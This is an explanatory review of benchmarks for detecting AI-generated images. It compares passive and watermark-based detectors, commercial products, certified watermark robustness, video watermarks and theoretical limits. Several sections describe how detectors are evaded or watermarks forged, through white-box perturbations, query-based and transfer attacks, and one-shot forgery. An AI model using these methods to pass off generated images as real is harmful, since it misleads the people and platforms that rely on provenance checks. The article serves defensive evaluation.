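Guo and colleagues put passive and watermark-based detectors through the same tests to help platforms choose a detector. Their benchmark, ImageDetectBench, has four datasets, each with 11,000 photographs and 11,000 AI-generated images. Each dataset pairs one collection of photographs with images from one generator: Stable Diffusion, DALL-E 3, DeepFloyd IF or Hunyuan-DiT. The generators were prompted with the photographs' captions, so the real and generated images show similar subjects and a detector cannot easily separate them by content.

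### Accuracy and speed without an attacker

Three of the passive detectors come from academic research. UnivCLIP uses features from CLIP, a large pretrained image model. FreqDetect analyzes an image's frequencies, and DE-FAKE analyzes an image together with a caption. The watermark-based detectors are Tree-Ring, Stable Signature, StegaStamp, and Smoothed StegaStamp, a version of StegaStamp with certified robustness.

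| Detector | Type | Accuracy on unaltered images | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DE-FAKE | Passive | 0.965 | 0.324 |
| UnivCLIP | Passive | 0.958 | 0.0065 |
| FreqDetect | Passive | 0.815 | 0.0007 |
| StegaStamp | Watermark | 1.00 | 0.0067 |
| Smoothed StegaStamp | Watermark | 1.00 | 0.0068 |
| Tree-Ring | Watermark | 1.00 | 2.17 |
| Stable Signature | Watermark | 0.99 | 0.0139 |

The accuracies are averages over the four datasets, except for Tree-Ring and Stable Signature, whose public versions could mark only the Stable Diffusion images.

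The passive detectors had an advantage in this test because their training images came from the same sources as the test images. When Guo and colleagues tried them on the other datasets, accuracy was 29% lower on average. The version of UnivCLIP trained on the DeepFloyd IF dataset was 99% accurate on that dataset but 58% accurate on the DALL-E 3 dataset. The 2021 study found a similar weakness with unfamiliar fakes, but in Guo and colleagues' test the photographs changed along with the generator, so either could have caused the drop.

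DE-FAKE wrongly flagged between 1% and 6% of real images, depending on the dataset, while the watermark-based detectors flagged almost none. Guo and colleagues set the watermark thresholds to keep the false positive rate below 1 in 10,000, but the 1,000 real test images per dataset are too few to confirm a rate that low.

Passive detectors have improved since then. *HEDGE* (2026) describes one that averaged 98.3% on five standard benchmarks, compared with 65.6% for the method behind UnivCLIP. Compression and resizing barely affected the new detector. But at least one of the benchmarks shares image sources with the detector's training data, so the detector may do worse on unfamiliar images.

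Guo and colleagues also applied eight kinds of ordinary edits, including compression, noise and blurring. Under moderate JPEG compression, Smoothed StegaStamp kept an accuracy of 1.00, while DE-FAKE, the best passive detector, fell to 0.88. Under heavier compression, Smoothed StegaStamp stayed at 0.99, but Tree-Ring fell to 0.88 and Stable Signature to 0.72. Guo and colleagues conclude in their summary that watermarks outperform passive detectors under all conditions, but their detailed results support this only "in most cases" for Tree-Ring and Stable Signature.

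They also describe Smoothed StegaStamp as two orders of magnitude faster than DE-FAKE, but their measurements give a factor of about 48. Most of this gap arises because DE-FAKE writes a caption for each image, while UnivCLIP, which also works without watermarks, is nearly as accurate and about as fast as StegaStamp. At the estimated 3,000 images a second on X, a platform would need about 20 graphics processors like the benchmark's to run Smoothed StegaStamp, 970 for DE-FAKE and 6,500 for Tree-Ring.

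### Accuracy under attack

Two of the benchmark's three adversarial attacks are black-box. One, like the query-based WEvade, uses only the detector's yes-or-no answers and always fools the detector eventually, so the relevant measure is how much the attack damages the image. The other uses the detector's scores and must keep its changes below a set size, so it is judged by how often it succeeds.

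Smoothed StegaStamp did well against both attacks. The first could remove its watermark only by badly damaging the images, and the second rarely succeeded, even with up to 10,000 queries per image. DE-FAKE did much worse. The first attack evaded it with little damage to the images, and the second made it miss more than 20% of generated images.

The white-box attack defeated every detector that Guo and colleagues tried it on. They did not try it on Tree-Ring, which needed too much memory, or on the commercial detectors, which are not public. Changing each colour value by at most 0.01, or about 2.5 of the 255 steps, was enough to make the detectors miss all the generated images. DE-FAKE failed at 0.003. The watermarks took a larger change to fool, but a viewer would be unlikely to notice either change.

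### Commercial detectors

The benchmark's other two passive detectors are commercial products from Hive and Illuminarty. Because of a daily limit on queries, Guo and colleagues could test them on only 100 generated and 100 real images. Hive classified all 200 correctly, and Illuminarty was right on 80%.

After Guo and colleagues added strong random noise, Hive's accuracy fell to 88% and Illuminarty's to 57%. Hive missed 23 of the 100 generated images. Illuminarty missed 86 and no longer flagged any real ones, so it was classifying almost everything as real. StegaStamp and Smoothed StegaStamp stayed at 100%, but they had been trained on noisy images, and Hive and Illuminarty have not disclosed whether their detectors were.

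Hive did much worse in a newer comparison. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial detectors on 79 fake and 21 real images chosen to be difficult.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real images passed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 98.7% | 85.7% |
| Reality Defender | 83.5% | 90.5% |
| TruthScan | 35.4% | 100% |
| Hive | 30.4% | 100% |
| Sightengine | 25.3% | 100% |

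The fakes in this test were mostly very small images, which lack fine detail that a detector might use. They also included face swaps, video stills and real photographs with a small AI edit, whereas every fake in Guo and colleagues' test was generated entirely by Stable Diffusion. Hive's scores still ranked fakes above real images fairly well, with an AUC of 0.90, so a lower threshold would have caught more fakes.

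The set is too small to show how often these products raise false alarms. A detector that correctly labels all 21 real images could still wrongly flag more than 10% of real images in general. Deshmukh and colleagues present the test as a way to find weaknesses rather than to estimate accuracy in normal use.

### What a certified watermark guarantees

Smoothed StegaStamp uses a method from *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) that can add certified robustness to any watermark made of bits. The detector makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and decodes a watermark from every copy. It then calculates the bitwise accuracy of each decoded watermark and flags the image if the median accuracy reaches the threshold.

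The guarantee comes from the noise. When an attacker's change is small compared with the noise, noisy copies of the changed image are statistically very similar to noisy copies of the original, so the decoder's results on them must also be similar. This holds even if the attacker knows everything about the detector, including the true watermark.

The proof measures a change by its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. Let R be the largest change to guard against, σ the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If a share Φ(R/σ) of the original's noisy copies have a bitwise accuracy of at least b, then the median bitwise accuracy is still at least b after any change of at most R.

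Jiang and colleagues mainly used a σ of 0.1. For a change of size 0.1, Φ(1) is about 0.84, so if 84% of a watermarked image's noisy copies reach the threshold, no change of that size can remove the watermark. The same guarantee requires about 98% of the copies for a change of 0.2, and about 99.9% for 0.3. The guarantee against forgery works in reverse. If 84% of a real image's noisy copies fall below the threshold, no change of size 0.1 can make the detector flag it.

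The detector estimates these shares from a limited number of copies, which limits the size of the change it can certify. With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, as in the paper's main tests, the limit is about 0.32, even if every copy reaches the threshold. With the 100 copies used in ImageDetectBench, it is about 0.15.

These are tiny changes. The test images were 128 by 128 pixels, so each had 49,152 colour values. A change of 0.32 spread evenly over all of them would alter each value by less than half of one of the 255 steps. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover brightening the whole image by a single step, which nobody would notice.

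More noise can allow larger certified changes, but too much makes the decoder misread the copies. Jiang and colleagues found that training the decoder on noisy images helped. They also found that calculating one median for the whole watermark worked better than taking a majority vote on each bit, because it accounts for how errors in different bits occur together.

The ℓ2 norm is also a poor measure of visible change. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel hardly alters its appearance but can change a large share of the colour values, so a small crop or rotation may fall far outside the guarantee.

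In practice, smoothing helped even with changes larger than the proof covers. As Jiang and colleagues increased JPEG compression, the ordinary version of HiDDeN eventually missed 25% of watermarked images, while the smoothed version missed almost none. But this is an experimental result for one kind of edit, and a different attack could still succeed.

Guo and colleagues recommend Smoothed StegaStamp as the best detector in their benchmark, but Hu and colleagues' transfer attack usually evaded this detector without access to it. The results are compatible because the transfer attack makes changes larger than the certified size and the benchmark did not include that attack. The benchmark's only attacks without access to the detector were ordinary edits, although Gong's group had made the transfer attack public months earlier. The recommendation therefore rests on tests that left out a serious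 threat to a company that keeps its detector private.

### Forging a watermark

Forgery was much harder than removal in the benchmark's black-box tests. Passive detectors were vulnerable to both, but attempts to forge a watermark either failed or badly damaged the real image.

This is expected because only about one 32-bit string in 18,000 matches a watermark closely enough for the detector to flag the image. An attacker removing a watermark can aim for almost any other string, while a forger has to find one of the few that match closely enough.

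An attacker with the decoder can search for the right string directly. In the white-box tests, changes of at most 0.005, half the size needed for removal, made every detector flag all the real images.

A forger can also copy a watermark from one image to another. In *Transferable Black-Box One-Shot Forging of Watermarks via Image Preference Models*, Souček, Rebuffi and colleagues (2025) estimated the hidden pattern in a single watermarked image and added it to an unrelated one. They did not need access to the detector or any knowledge of the watermarking method.

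The tests covered four watermarks, with 100 images each. The average bitwise accuracy of the forged watermark was 1.00 for CIN, 0.83 for both MBRS and Meta's Video Seal, and 0.61 for TrustMark. The MBRS forgeries were far above the detection threshold of about 0.61 for a 256-bit watermark.

Souček and colleagues did not test StegaStamp, so their results do not directly contradict the benchmark, but they show that a watermark can resist query-based forgery and still be forged in another way. Their attack works because many decoders accept the same pattern on any image. TrustMark was harder to forge, possibly because its decoder depends more on the image. They suggest training decoders to reject a watermark taken from a different image. The attack does not apply to watermarks such as Tree-Ring, which affect the content of the image.

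### Combining the frames of a video

A detector has many chances to find a watermark in a video. In *VideoMarkBench*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps, using 1,350 videos from Stable Video Diffusion, OpenAI's Sora and Hunyuan Video. They compared four watermarks. Two of them, StegaStamp and Video Seal, produce a separate result for each frame, so the researchers tried seven ways of combining those results, including averages, medians and majority votes.

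The choice of detector made little difference on unaltered videos. The detectors missed at most 0.5% of the watermarked videos in any group and wrongly flagged none of the 1,000 real videos.

Under attack, the best detection rule depended on whether the attacker was trying to remove a watermark or forge one. One rule flags a video if a minimum number of its frames have a watermark, with the minimum chosen to keep false alarms below 1 in 10,000. For StegaStamp, that minimum is two frames, even for Sora's 150-frame videos. This rule was the most resistant to removal, since an attacker would have to remove the watermark from at least 149 frames, but the least resistant to forgery, since a forger would need to fool the detector on only two. A majority vote was the most resistant to forgery because a forger would have to alter about half the frames.

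The calculation also assumes that false alarms in different frames are independent. Neighbouring frames of a real video look almost the same, so a decoder that makes a mistake on one may well repeat it on the next.

Jiang and colleagues also considered an attacker who leaves important frames alone and changes others as much as necessary. Averages, which Video Seal normally uses, did badly against this attack because a few extreme frames can dominate them, while medians held up better.

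Even with the best way of combining frames, a white-box attacker could use small changes to make the detectors miss every watermarked video and flag every real one. The attack worked on all three watermarks in this test, which left out VideoShield because of its memory requirements. Ordinary compression and cropping also removed some watermarks. Query-based forgery failed again, with false positive rates close to zero after 1,000 queries.

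### Limits on any watermark

Detection of a faint watermark cannot be guaranteed against changes as large as the watermark itself, because subtracting the watermark would restore the original image, which the detector should not flag. A company can make the watermark stronger, but at some point people will see it.

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved that if an attacker can change more than half of a watermark's encoded bits, no detector can both reliably catch the altered content and avoid false alarms. This limit does not depend on visibility.

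If an attacker replaces every bit with the result of a coin toss, about half the bits change, leaving a random string with no trace of the watermark. A detector that rarely gives false alarms has to treat random strings as unmarked, so it will miss this one. Half is the exact limit, because Francati and colleagues constructed codes that survive independent changes to any smaller share of the bits.

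The theorem concerns encoded bits rather than pixels, so it doesn't establish how much an attacker would have to damage the picture. For one recent watermark, cropping and resizing the image flipped about half of the hidden bits, which erased the watermark but left the picture looking intact.

Francati and colleagues also describe an earlier, broader proof, *Watermarks in the Sand*. It shows that an attacker who can keep making small edits, and can check that each result is still good, will eventually remove any watermark, but it gives no estimate of how many edits this would take.

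### Where watermarks do not apply

Guo and colleagues recommend watermark-based detectors wherever both kinds can be used. Their results support this for ordinary edits and query-based attacks, provided the company chooses a robust watermark. They also recommend training detectors on images with ordinary edits.

They give two exceptions: images that were in circulation before companies introduced watermarks, and images from public models that someone has modified to leave out the watermark. Deshmukh and colleagues add images from generators whose makers decline to take part.

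Only passive detectors can help with these images. Guo and colleagues advise training them on images from many generators and photographs from many sources, including compressed, noisy and otherwise altered versions of both.
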